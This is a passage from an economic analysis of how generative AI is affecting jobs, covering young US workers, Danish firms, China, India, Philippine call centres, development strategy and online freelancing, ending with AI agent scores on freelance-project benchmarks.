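Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may understate how much higher rates hurt office jobs in technology and finance.

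Controlling for education makes a much bigger difference. Something other than AI may have affected graduates, such as a worse education during the pandemic, in which case the control correctly removes that effect. Or AI may be best at replacing the knowledge people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. These data can't show which explanation is right.

Over-hiring during the pandemic can explain some of the decline, but probably not most of it. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its pre-pandemic level around November 2022. If firms had only been correcting earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for another 17 points.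 Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes the results very little.

A more serious problem is that the decline looks much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error was wide enough that the true gap could be zero. In the payroll data, the gap was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The payroll sample has a higher share of large firms and of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole, so the 19 percent gap may be well above the American average.

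Evidence from other data is mixed too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose in more exposed sectors through 2024. It also cites Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries, although part of that decline may have begun before ChatGPT. According to readysaltedcode's *The Young Worker Problem*, Massenkoff and McCrory tracked how often young Americans start new jobs. Entry into more and less exposed jobs moved together until 2024, when the monthly rate of entry into the more exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point. Because the drop came so late, AI explains it better than interest rates do.

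Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the timing of the fall in job adverts there should help to distinguish the effect of higher rates from that of ChatGPT. Researchers writing in ProMarket used all the adverts on the public employment service's website and found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the slowdown in 2022 and early 2023. The American payroll gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, which is harder to explain without AI, but the size of the gap nationwide is still very uncertain.

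### Danish firms with and without AI

All these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do, without knowing whether their employers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard collected that information in Denmark by surveying workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including customer support, office work and software development. They linked the answers to government records of earnings, hours and jobs. The latest survey, from late 2024, has responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

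Where employers encouraged AI use and provided both a company chatbot and training, 93 percent of workers had used chatbots at work and 28 percent used them every day. Yet by December 2024, workers who used chatbots had the same average earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even of daily users.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as in the American data, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. If companies were replacing junior staff with chatbots, employment should have fallen more where they had adopted chatbots.

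Most chatbot users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, especially to IT support and clerical jobs, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. The moves into clerical work are surprising because clerical jobs rank as most at risk on exposure scores.

The comparison would miss effects that are the same for all employers. If small businesses start doing their own bookkeeping with ChatGPT, accountancy firms lose work whether or not they use AI, so comparing the firms would show no difference. The Danish records also end 18 months before the latest American payroll data. They are strong evidence that firms adopting chatbots hadn't cut junior jobs by the end of 2024, but they can't rule out that AI contributed to the gap in the United States, which kept growing afterwards.

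### China and India

The World Bank says evidence for low- and middle-income countries is more limited. China is the most important exception to the average result for these countries. According to the World Bank's summary, a study of Chinese job adverts from 2018 to 2024 found considerable displacement by generative AI, with the largest effects on entry-level, well-paid and high-education positions, especially in larger and richer cities.

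These losses appeared in China, an upper-middle-income country, by 2024, within about two years of ChatGPT's release. So AI's effects on jobs can reach an upper-middle-income country soon after they reach the United States. The losses were concentrated in rich cities, which suggests that a city's own wages and firms may matter more than the country's income group.

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, reach a more positive conclusion about China. They counted 1.6 million adverts for AI-related jobs and compared wages in cities with more and fewer of them. Wages were about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher for each additional 1,000 adverts in a city, or 20 to 30 yuan a month for someone earning 10,000. Women gained 0.5 to 0.7 percent, while men had no measurable gain. The gains were largest in western provinces and in the main clusters of AI companies.

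This doesn't contradict the finding on displacement, because the wage data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and so cover earlier kinds of AI. Counting AI jobs also shows where firms are hiring AI specialists, not where they are using AI to replace clerks. Although the researchers controlled for many differences between cities, a strong local economy may still explain both the AI jobs and the higher wages.

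Copestake and others, cited by Fang and colleagues, used millions of online job adverts to study India. They found that demand for AI skills has grown quickly since 2015, and that firms that adopted AI hired fewer people for other jobs. Most of that period was before ChatGPT. More recently, according to the World Bank, generative AI has cut monthly job listings across South Asia by about 20 percent for the white-collar jobs that are most exposed to AI and that it can readily replace. These jobs include work for foreign customers.

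The sectors most exposed to AI gained a larger share of employment in developing countries between 2012 and 2023, but mostly before generative AI. The World Bank used the two most recent years with suitable data for each country, so some countries' figures may not include any data from after ChatGPT's release.

The same sectors also grew in high-income countries over this period, but that growth didn't prevent the later fall in adverts. The growth probably reflects the usual movement from farms to offices as economies develop. A growing sector can also cut the jobs that AI affects. A bank that opens branches and hires drivers, guards and loan officers can employ more people even if it stops recruiting data-entry clerks. The figures therefore don't show that exposed occupations in poorer countries are safe.

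### Have losses come before gains?

ILO and World Bank researchers predicted that AI would disrupt jobs in developing countries before it brought benefits, because poor internet access would hold back the benefits more than the job losses. The results so far don't show this for developing countries in general, because the average fall in adverts for jobs that AI could replace is too small to distinguish from zero.

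There is little sign of large gains either. According to the World Bank, the share of job adverts asking for AI skills in the first half of 2025 was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. In low- and middle-income countries, software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40 percent of the jobs asking for AI skills in 2024. Studies of China have found that AI raises productivity mostly at large firms and those that were already productive. The World Bank concludes that low adoption limits both job losses and job gains in developing countries.

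If low adoption is holding back both job losses and gains, the two could arrive at about the same time once firms use AI more, rather than losses coming first. Studies of job adverts can't show which will happen, because they cover only hiring and not earnings in the jobs that AI is supposed to help.

South Asia fits the prediction best, because job listings there have fallen before any broad productivity gain has appeared in the data. But the prediction was about local workers' internet access, and foreign customers' decisions may explain some of the decline instead, though workers there would still experience the losses first.

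### Why the effect may be invisible

The insignificant result for poorer countries could mean that AI has had no effect on hiring there. Employers may have little to gain from replacing low-wage workers, or may not use AI enough to try.

The data could also be missing a real effect. In lower-middle-income countries, about 83 percent of employment is informal, and employers seldom advertise such jobs online. If half of all formal vacancies appear online, adverts cover less than a tenth of the country's jobs. Coverage is probably better for office jobs, but the data would still miss the clerk a ministry recruits through an entrance exam, or the cousin a shop owner hires to keep the accounts. The World Bank warns that the available data don't fully represent low- and middle-income countries.

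Changes in coverage can also hide a fall in vacancies. If office vacancies drop by 5 percent while the share advertised online grows by 10 percent, the number of online adverts rises by 4.5 percent. Comparing two groups of occupations removes this distortion only if the share advertised online has grown equally fast in both.

Researchers may also sort jobs into the wrong groups. Most research on AI and employment relies on O*NET, the American database of tasks, which takes three to five years to revise fully and fits Chinese jobs poorly, according to Yicai Global's *China's Labor Market in AI Era*. Suppose AI reduces adverts for replaceable jobs by 10 percent and doesn't affect the others. If a fifth of the jobs in each group belong in the other one, adverts will fall by 8 percent in the group labelled replaceable and by 2 percent in the comparison group. The estimated effect is then 6 percent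 instead of 10. If scores based on American tasks fit poorer countries worse, this error would make the effect there look smaller than it is.

Large employers could bias the result in the opposite direction, because they are more likely both to advertise online and to use advanced AI. Online adverts might therefore exaggerate AI's effect in a country where most businesses are tiny.

### A later effect, and the arrival of agents

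Another possibility is that the effect reaches poorer countries after the data end. Microsoft's figures suggest that the average middle-income country is about three years behind the average rich one in the share of people using AI. In the United States, the gap in adverts averaged 6 percent in the year to November 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release. If hiring in middle-income countries follows with the same three-year delay, a similar gap would appear there in the year to November 2026. The cross-country data end in mid-2025, before such a gap would appear.

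A small effect by mid-2025 is therefore to be expected whether poorer countries are about three years behind or AI never has much effect there. Job adverts from 2026 and 2027 should help to distinguish these possibilities. But the delay could differ between hiring and use, because much of the early use in poorer countries is for schoolwork.

The age of the data matters in rich countries too. Studies with data ending in 2024 or mid-2025 mostly describe the effects of chatbots and of tools that help people write text or code. Agents have since become much more common and could replace work that chatbots only speed up, so these studies' estimates may be too low for late 2026. The earlier data are more useful for identifying which workers employers stop hiring first than for predicting how many they will stop hiring.

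The American payrolls are the only records here that run into 2026. The gap for young workers grew by 15 percentage points in the 32 months to July 2025, almost half a point a month, and by another 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026, slightly over a third of a point a month. So the gap did not suddenly start growing faster as agents spread, up to June. But firms may need more time to reorganize work around agents, and the newest agents came out after these data end.

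## Outsourced office work in the Philippines, India and elsewhere

National payroll data and job adverts rarely show where an office worker's customers are, but in outsourcing this is usually clear. Nearly three-quarters of the clients of Philippine contact centres are in the United States, according to *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study that draws on interviews with 40 exporters in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. If foreign customers bring AI's effects to middle-income countries early, those effects should appear first in outsourcing offices.

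### How the jobs moved abroad

American companies began moving call-centre jobs to cheaper countries in large numbers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Rogelberg in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. The Philippines had allowed full foreign ownership since the early 1990s and introduced tax breaks in special economic zones in 1995. It overtook India as the largest call-centre employer about 15 years ago. Its exports of digitally delivered services, which include software as well as phone support, grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, or about 11 percent a year.

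Companies outsourced this work mainly because pay was low, but also because workers spoke good English and were familiar with American culture. Rogelberg reports that Filipino agents earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

The industry took more than two decades to reach its present size, and suppliers had to recruit and train people for each new contract. It could shrink much faster. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes a complaint by former employees of the outsourcing company TTEC, who say they lost their jobs because the American phone company Verizon ended its contract. TTEC has allegedly suspended at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Whatever Verizon's reasons were, a Philippine supplier can do little to keep such jobs once a large customer leaves.

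### Why customers abroad set the pace

A contact-centre agent in Manila usually works with the client's procedures and customer records, so her employer can't automate much without the client's agreement. American clients can therefore delay AI in Manila as well as introduce it. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that clients were the biggest obstacle to adopting AI in contact centres. Many clients have old systems and poor data, and many hesitate to pay for automation before they know how much it will save.

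Clients also push suppliers to automate. They often demand a guarantee that costs will fall every year, and they can ask for new terms or leave when a contract comes up for renewal, typically every few years. Offshored work is also easier to automate because it comes with digital records.

A client that wants AI to do the work can buy a system and end the contract, or keep the contract and demand a much lower price because the supplier's software will handle many of the calls. Agents lose work either way, but the supplier keeps some of the revenue if it automates the work itself. Much of that revenue could still leave the Philippines, because most contact-centre firms there are foreign-owned and their parent companies may develop and host the AI elsewhere.

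The poorest countries have little outsourced office work to lose to AI. The 44 least developed countries together supplied 0.2 percent of the world's exports of digitally delivered services in 2023, while India supplied 6 percent.

### A growing industry and a shrinking occupation

The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to figures from its trade association in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment grew 3.7 percent that year, and the association forecasts 3.6 percent growth for 2026. Companies were still opening offices late in the year. The call-centre operator TP, for example, opened one in October, according to Macayan's *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs* (2026).

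Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* gives a very different picture of the world as a whole. The company, which sells workforce data, found that call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 quarters before that.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Change |
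|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association, in The Straits Times | All outsourced IT and office work in the Philippines | 2025 | +3.7%, to about 1.9 million |
| Trade association, in The Straits Times | Philippine contact centres and business process management | 2025 | About +60,000, to 1.68 million |
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | December 2023 to 2026 | −5.3% |
| Unemployment figures, in Rogelberg | Unemployment rate in the Philippines | 2021 to July 2026 | From 9% to about 5% |

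Customer-service employment can grow in the Philippines while the world total falls if other countries lose enough jobs. Bjurman Bergman and Wang estimate that the Philippines has about 40 percent of the world's outsourced customer-service jobs. If it had the same share of Revelio's total, and Philippine employment had grown by 5 percent, employment elsewhere would have fallen by 12 percent. Its share of Revelio's total may be smaller, because Revelio also counts agents whom companies employ directly. With a share of 20 percent and the same growth, the fall elsewhere would be 8 percent. A fall of that size is plausible, because Revelio reports that the decline began in high-income countries.

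But call-centre employment in middle-income countries has also stalled or declined since ChatGPT's release, while other white-collar employment there has kept growing, according to Revelio. Before then, the two grew in step. Some exporters have clearly lost jobs. Jamaica's industry association wants to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs, according to Sharma (2026), in *QA*. AI may not be the reason, however, because a country can also lose such jobs to a cheaper competitor.

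The sources also count different occupations. The association's contact-centre segment includes people who do accounting, payroll and other office work for foreign clients. If a company moved 100 agents from answering phones to processing invoices, the association's total would stay the same, but a count of call-centre workers alone would fall by 100.

Both sources also have weaknesses. Revelio relies largely on online professional profiles, which many new agents may not have and people may not update when they change jobs. The association represents an industry that wants to reassure clients and investors, and its headcount could include people who have no work. Philippine law lets employers suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, which the industry calls "floating status". Ammachchi reports that, according to labour unions, thousands of workers are in this position.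 That number is too small to turn growth of 60,000 into a large fall, but the practice makes layoffs harder to see.

The unemployment rate can't show whether AI is displacing office workers on a large scale. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, argues that if it were, unemployment should be rising in the Philippines and India. But the outsourcing industry provides only about 3.7 percent of Philippine jobs. If the industry dismissed a tenth of its workers and none found other work, unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point, which the recovery from the pandemic could easily hide.

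The growth of the Philippine industry is evidence against an early collapse in outsourcing. If Revelio is right about where the decline began, call centres in rich countries lost jobs first, and the Philippines, the largest exporter, was still adding jobs at least a year later.

### Fewer adverts while employment grows

The headcount doesn't show how sharply Philippine job adverts fell. By 2024, adverts for call-centre and enquiry clerks, software developers and IT managers had each fallen by more than half since ChatGPT's release, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. Adverts for shop assistants rose over the same period.

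An industry can grow while it hires half as many school leavers and graduates, because most new agents replace people who leave. Suppose a centre has 1,000 agents. If 40 percent of them leave each year and the centre grows by 8 percent, it hires 480 people. If 20 percent leave and it grows by 4 percent, it hires 240. Some firms report that fewer new recruits leave now that the firms train them with AI.

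The fall in adverts may have other causes. Companies everywhere hired heavily in 2021 and 2022. Shop assistants are also a weak comparison because their jobs don't depend on American companies' budgets. Still, the adverts suggest that young people could struggle to find a first office job well before the industry's headcount falls.

In the trade association's survey, only 8 percent of exporters said AI had cost jobs, while 13 percent said it had created them. These are shares of firms, so they don show whether jobs rose or fell overall. Concentrix alone employs about 100,000 people in the Philippines. A 5 percent cut at a company that size would remove 5,000 jobs, while 50 small firms hiring 20 people each would add only 1,000. Investors seem more worried than the firms. Outsourcing companies' share prices fell sharply around ChatGPT's release, and recovered least at the companies that depended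 most on contact centres.

In July 2026 the association lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The original target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year from 2025, so it was probably out of reach anyway. Reaching the top of the new range would require growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the recent rate, while the bottom is slightly below the 2025 level.

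Employment growth has slowed mostly alongside revenue growth. According to Ammachchi, revenue growth is forecast to fall from 9.2 percent in 2023 to 5.3 percent in 2026, and employment growth from 8.2 to 3.6 percent. If Philippine firms were quickly replacing agents with their own software while charging the same prices, revenue per worker would be rising fast, but the 2026 forecast implies a rise of only 1.6 percent.

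Foreign customers may be paying less per call, or sending less work because they have automated some of it. They may also be worried about a bill in the US Congress and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission that would discourage companies from using call centres abroad. The Straits Times notes that clients could postpone expansion before any rule takes effect.

### How much demand has to grow

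The call-centre study mentioned earlier, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, compared agents who had an AI assistant with agents who didn't yet have it. Output per hour was 15 percent higher with the assistant, and beginners gained the most, but this doesn't show whether the company later hired fewer people.

AI tools that benefit beginners most could help or hurt the Philippines. Some contact centres report that AI training tools, which stage mock calls and point out mistakes, get new agents up to standard 20 percent faster. Software that changes an agent's accent during a call could let companies recruit in places outside Manila where fewer applicants pass the speaking test. But the same tools could help a cheaper country with less experience and stronger accents compete for the contracts.

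If each agent handles 15 percent more calls, the centre needs 15 percent more calls to keep everyone employed. The labour cost of a call falls by 13 percent, since 1/1.15 is 0.87. The price falls by less, because it also covers rent, equipment, managers and profit. The table assumes that the client receives the whole saving and that the software is free:

| Agents' pay as a share of the price | Fall in the price of a call | Extra calls needed for each 1% off the price |
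|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

If agents' pay is 60 percent of the price and the supplier keeps half the saving, the price falls by only 3.9 percent (bottom row). Any charge for the software makes the price cut even smaller.

Slok thinks demand will grow enough. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. In Slok's view, cheaper calls lead companies to serve more customers, in more ways and in more markets. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what companies do, because callers usually don't pay for the service. Cheaper support won't make a bank's customers lose their cards more often, so the extra calls have to come from companies answering faster, opening their phone lines at night, or offering support where they had none.

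Slok's evidence is that Philippine employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. Most of that growth came before companies had generative AI, and it has slowed since. The Philippines could also be gaining work at the expense of other countries. Suppose it handles 40 of every 100 calls in the world, AI makes all agents 15 percent more productive, and the total number of calls stays the same. The Philippines then has to handle 46 calls to keep all its agents employed. If it does, other countries handle 54 calls instead of 60, so their employment falls by 22 percent and world employment falls by 13 percent, even though Philippine employment stays the same.

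In that example, employment in Manila holds steady without any Jevons effect. The trade association and Revelio have found a similar pattern, with growth in the Philippines and a decline that began in rich countries. Such protection is temporary, because the Philippines can't keep taking a larger share forever.

Demand has to grow much more to keep all agents employed if AI handles some calls alone. Some contact-centre firms expect it to take over up to half of simple tasks and calls, such as password resets, within about three years. If simple work takes up 40 percent of agents' time and AI takes over half of it, agents lose a fifth of their work. If an AI assistant also makes them 15 percent more productive at the rest, keeping them all requires 44 percent more work (1.15/0.8 = 1.44), or growth of about 13 percent a year for three years. The Philippine industry's revenue is growing by about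 5 percent a year. Three years of growth at that rate would roughly offset the productivity gain from the assistant, but not the loss of the simple calls as well. The amount of work could grow faster than revenue if prices fall, though probably not by enough to make up the difference.

The remaining calls would also be harder. Agents would spend more time on complaints, financial transactions and problems that involve several systems. Only about 15 percent of applicants are good enough for today's jobs, so firms could run short of skilled agents while turning away many people who would once have qualified.

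Many workers who leave the industry already take a pay cut. According to Revelio, only 10.8 percent of former call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar occupations, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The large operators' plans suggest that they expect AI to do more than assist workers. TP, which opened the new Philippine site in October, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, a competitor, has said that AI agents could cut customer-support costs by 25 to 50 percent. These are targets and sales pitches, but savings near 50 percent would be hard to reach without employing far fewer people per call.

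### Fewer adverts and more exports in South Asia

India's outsourcing industry is larger than the Philippine one and does higher-skilled work. It employs more than five million people, mostly in software and IT services. ITIF's *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South’s IT Services Sector* (2024) forecast that AI would disrupt employment and export growth in industries like India's.

So far, hiring for outsourced office work has slowed, but exports have not. Ohnsorge (2026), in *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, compared job adverts in South Asia before and after ChatGPT's release and found that adverts for outsourcing occupations fell relative to those for other occupations. India's exports of computer services surged over the same period, to mid-2025.

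AI may have let these companies do more work with fewer recruits. But exports can grow faster than job adverts for a few years without AI, because adverts measure only new hiring and exports depend on the whole workforce. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 could have grown for a while without advertising much. Exports are also measured in dollars, so they rise when companies move into better-paid work.

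Demand has shifted towards people who can work with AI. The share of South Asian job adverts that mention AI skills rose from 2.9 percent in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia*. These jobs pay about 30 percent more than other professional jobs, the South Asian Herald reports. Data-entry clerks who lose their jobs are unlikely to get them.

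The best evidence on the role of foreign customers comes from job adverts by 196,202 firms in the region. The World Bank divided the firms into affiliates of foreign multinationals, suppliers with foreign customers, and local firms without foreign customers. It estimated that, after ChatGPT's release, job adverts by a firm three-quarters of the way up the ranking of exposure to AI fell by 1.6 percent relative to those by a firm a quarter of the way up.

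The 1.6 percent figure is much smaller than the 20 percent fall in South Asian listings described earlier because it comes from comparing firms, and even a highly exposed firm also advertises for drivers, managers and salespeople. The 20 percent figure comes from comparing the most exposed and replaceable occupations with other jobs.

The World Bank attributes the larger slowdown at globally connected firms, mentioned earlier, to how easily a multinational can move an automated task from one country to another, as some American manufacturers did with assembly work in Mexico. A bank with its own office in Bangalore doesn't have to wait for a contract to end, and it already knows how the work is done. Independent suppliers probably face less of this pressure, because the customer has to take the work back from another company.

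Slower AI adoption by local firms could be the reason. Ruling this out would require comparing two teams in the same company that do the same work with the same software, one for foreign clients and one for Indian clients.

### A missing step on the development ladder

Many of the countries that became rich after 1960 started by exporting simple goods and moved on to ones that were harder to make. South Korea went from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) calls this sequence a development ladder. Companies won their first orders because wages were low, and their workers and managers then learned skills on the job that they took to other companies.

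As export factories became harder to build up, some governments hoped to start with digital services instead. Rwanda began investing heavily in internet infrastructure in 2013 to attract foreign firms. Kenya wants to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years. That would be ambitious even without AI, because all of Africa has about 1.2 million jobs in outsourced digital services.

AI Frontiers argues that AI could remove this step before these countries have used it. Software that costs almost nothing per call takes away the advantage of low wages. Liu's *Generative AI* builds a growth model to study a similar possibility, "premature de-professionalization", in which skilled services stop adding jobs at an earlier stage of development than they did in today's rich countries. The term is modeled on "premature deindustrialization" in manufacturing.

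The opposing argument is that AI makes services cheaper and easier to trade. In World Trade Organization simulations summarized by WITA, AI raises world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, with the largest growth in services that companies can deliver online. Translation software could let a Kenyan firm serve customers in Brazil or Japan. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD study, finds that countries that adopt AI slowly can also benefit from cheaper imports produced with it.

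However, more trade in digital services doesn't guarantee more jobs in poorer countries. If an American company sells an AI service to a Japanese bank, trade rises without creating any jobs in Nairobi. Lower prices help countries that import services, but exporters of call-centre work are paid less for it.

Established exporters are better placed than newcomers. The Philippines has experienced managers, long relationships with clients and many agents who can handle difficult calls, so it can try to move into healthcare administration or the supervision of AI systems. A new exporter usually has to win its first contracts with simple work, which AI can do most easily. If companies stop sending such work abroad, Kenya may never get the jobs it is planning for, even while employment in the Philippines is still growing.

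## Online freelancing, data work and ride-hailing

A freelance translator in Dhaka and a call-centre company in Manila both sell office work to foreign customers, but the translator's customers can stop buying as soon as they find something cheaper. The call-centre company usually has a contract that lasts a few years, while a translator who finds clients on a website such as Upwork or Fiverr may need to find new work every week.

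### Why freelancing shows changes early

On a freelancing platform, a client describes a project, such as a logo or a product description, and people from many countries bid for it. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that AI's early effects may not appear in employment statistics, because ordinary employment contracts adjust slowly and cover many different tasks. A freelance project is often a single task, and a client who starts using ChatGPT for it stops posting similar projects.

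The Online Labour Index, which the University of Oxford developed and now publishes with the ILO, tracks online freelancing by counting projects posted on 11 English-, Spanish- and Russian-language platforms. *Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi and colleagues, 2021) reports that postings grew by about 90 percent between mid-2016 and early 2021. India's share of the workers rose from 25 percent in 2017 to 33 percent in 2021, and Bangladesh's from 10 to 15 percent. India, Bangladesh and Pakistan together supplied more than half of all workers.

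Nobody knows how many people do this work. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) reports that the platforms had more than 160 million registered accounts by 2021, but many people register and never win a job.

Freelancing platforms spread quickly to poorer countries because they didn't need to open offices there. A worker needed a computer, an internet connection and a way to get paid. Indians were winning contracts on oDesk, an American platform that later became part of Upwork, within a few years of its launch in the mid-2000s. *The global polarisation of remote work* (2021), based on 1.76 million projects, found more activity in countries where prices are low and where English is an official language. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026) found that Kenyan freelancers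 can earn more from foreign clients than from local work, but that their income is irregular and they spend many unpaid hours looking for projects.

Some freelancers' clients are in middle-income countries. On Freelancer.com, India and the United States are the two most common countries for both employers and workers, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). A fall in postings therefore partly reflects how Indian businesses use AI.

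### Demand after ChatGPT

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) uses a difference-in-differences comparison of job posts on a large global platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21 percent relative to posts for work that needs more manual effort. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators came out.

The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more, but freelancers did not necessarily earn more overall. If clients used to post one job for $50 and one for $150, and the $50 job disappears, the average pay per job rises from $100 to $150 while total spending falls by a quarter.

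Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided more than three million job posts into 116 groups of skills. They judged that AI could replace freelancers in 12 groups, assist them in 59 and do little in the other 45. Posts in the replaceable groups fell by 25 percent relative to the unaffected ones, but by only 7 percent in absolute terms. This implies that demand for the unaffected skills grew by roughly a quarter, which accounts for most of the relative decline.

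Demand for some kinds of work changed much more than the averages. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent and posts for translation between Western European languages by 23 percent, while posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Short projects declined most. Even in work where AI mainly assists freelancers, clients posted fewer jobs for beginners, which resembles the slowdown in hiring of young Americans.

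*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that job posts and freelancers' bids both fell in the parts of the market exposed to AI, but bids fell less, so competition for each job increased. For example, if 100 jobs with 2,000 bids became 80 jobs with 1,800 bids, the average number of bids per job would rise from 20 to 22.5. Competition grew most in programming, because ChatGPT helped people from other fields write code. Most of the freelancers who moved into programming were already doing well.

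The most recent evidence comes from employees of OpenAI and Upwork, companies with an interest in the results. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between early 2023 and early 2025. They also compared how common 63 kinds of work were in ChatGPT conversations and on Upwork. Forty-three kinds lost share on Upwork if people used ChatGPT for them relatively often, or gained share if they didn't. The other 20 did the opposite, so people doing the work themselves with ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation.

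Projects that involved AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects of the same kind. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, so the AI projects seem to be bigger rather than better paid.

### Whether the worker's country matters

A job post doesn't show where the freelancer who would have been hired lives. Teutloff and colleagues' data included a field for the client's preferred country, but clients left it blank too often for it to be useful. Chin and colleagues don't break their results down by country.

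Qiao and colleagues compared countries, but only the United States with everywhere else. They followed individual freelancers until October 2023, with people in construction design as the comparison group. After ChatGPT's release, translators won about 9 percent fewer jobs and web developers about 6 percent more. They report that translators' earnings fell by 30 percent and web developers' rose by 66 percent, but these figures are much less reliable because most freelancers in the data won no job in a typical month, and the method gives a lot of weight to the difference between earning nothing and earning a little.

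Among translators, Qiao and colleagues found no significant difference between Americans and others. Among web developers, the number of jobs rose by about 16 percent for Americans and 6 percent for others. They explain that clients who no longer need translators stop hiring them regardless of country, whereas developers gain from AI only if they use it well, and Americans probably had better access to ChatGPT and more experience with it.

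This evidence is weak, though it is some of the most direct for the idea that poorer countries get the losses at once and the gains later. "Everywhere else" includes Germany as well as Bangladesh, and the margin of error for translators is about as large as the decline, so a real difference between countries could have gone unnoticed. Access to AI has also spread a lot since 2023.

The gains may not last either. In Qiao and colleagues' model, AI first helps freelancers by cutting the time a job takes, and later hurts them as more clients find they can manage without a freelancer. Web development may be approaching that later stage. Its share of Upwork posts fell by two percentage points in the year to early 2026, the largest fall of any category, according to Chin and colleagues. However, mobile development's share rose slightly more, so clients may only have moved from websites to apps.

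Losses in writing and translation probably affect women more than men. Stephany and colleagues found that women made up a far larger share of freelancers in this kind of work than in any other, in both India and the United States.

### Falling prices in Bangladesh

Counts of posts also don't measure changes in what clients pay. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 13 of those also said it was replacing freelancers. One described an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but said people now do it for one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, and AI and design templates second.

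Another freelancer said that when she asked why an offer was so low, the client answered that AI could do the job too. The client didn't need to use AI, or even be right about what it could do, to get a lower price. Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind" because each has to use AI to keep up, but clients expect to pay less when everyone works faster. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, and nobody in the sample said their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

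Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, tried to estimate which Kenyan freelancers are most at risk by scoring the tasks in four occupations. On a scale where higher numbers mean a greater threat to income, writers scored 0.05 and software developers 0.37. These scores are nearly the reverse of what happened to demand, which fell most clearly for writing. One reason may be that the model counts time saved on unpaid work, such as sending proposals, as a benefit that offsets losses in paid work. The saved time helps a freelancer who is alone in having it, but if everyone can send twice as many proposals, nobody has a better chance of winning a job. Freelancers Latif surveyed in Nairobi reported stronger competition.

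### AI agents that do whole projects

The early declines came from chatbots that could write text or draw pictures. Many freelance projects require more, such as an animated advert or a set of architectural drawings. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

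In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a result of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

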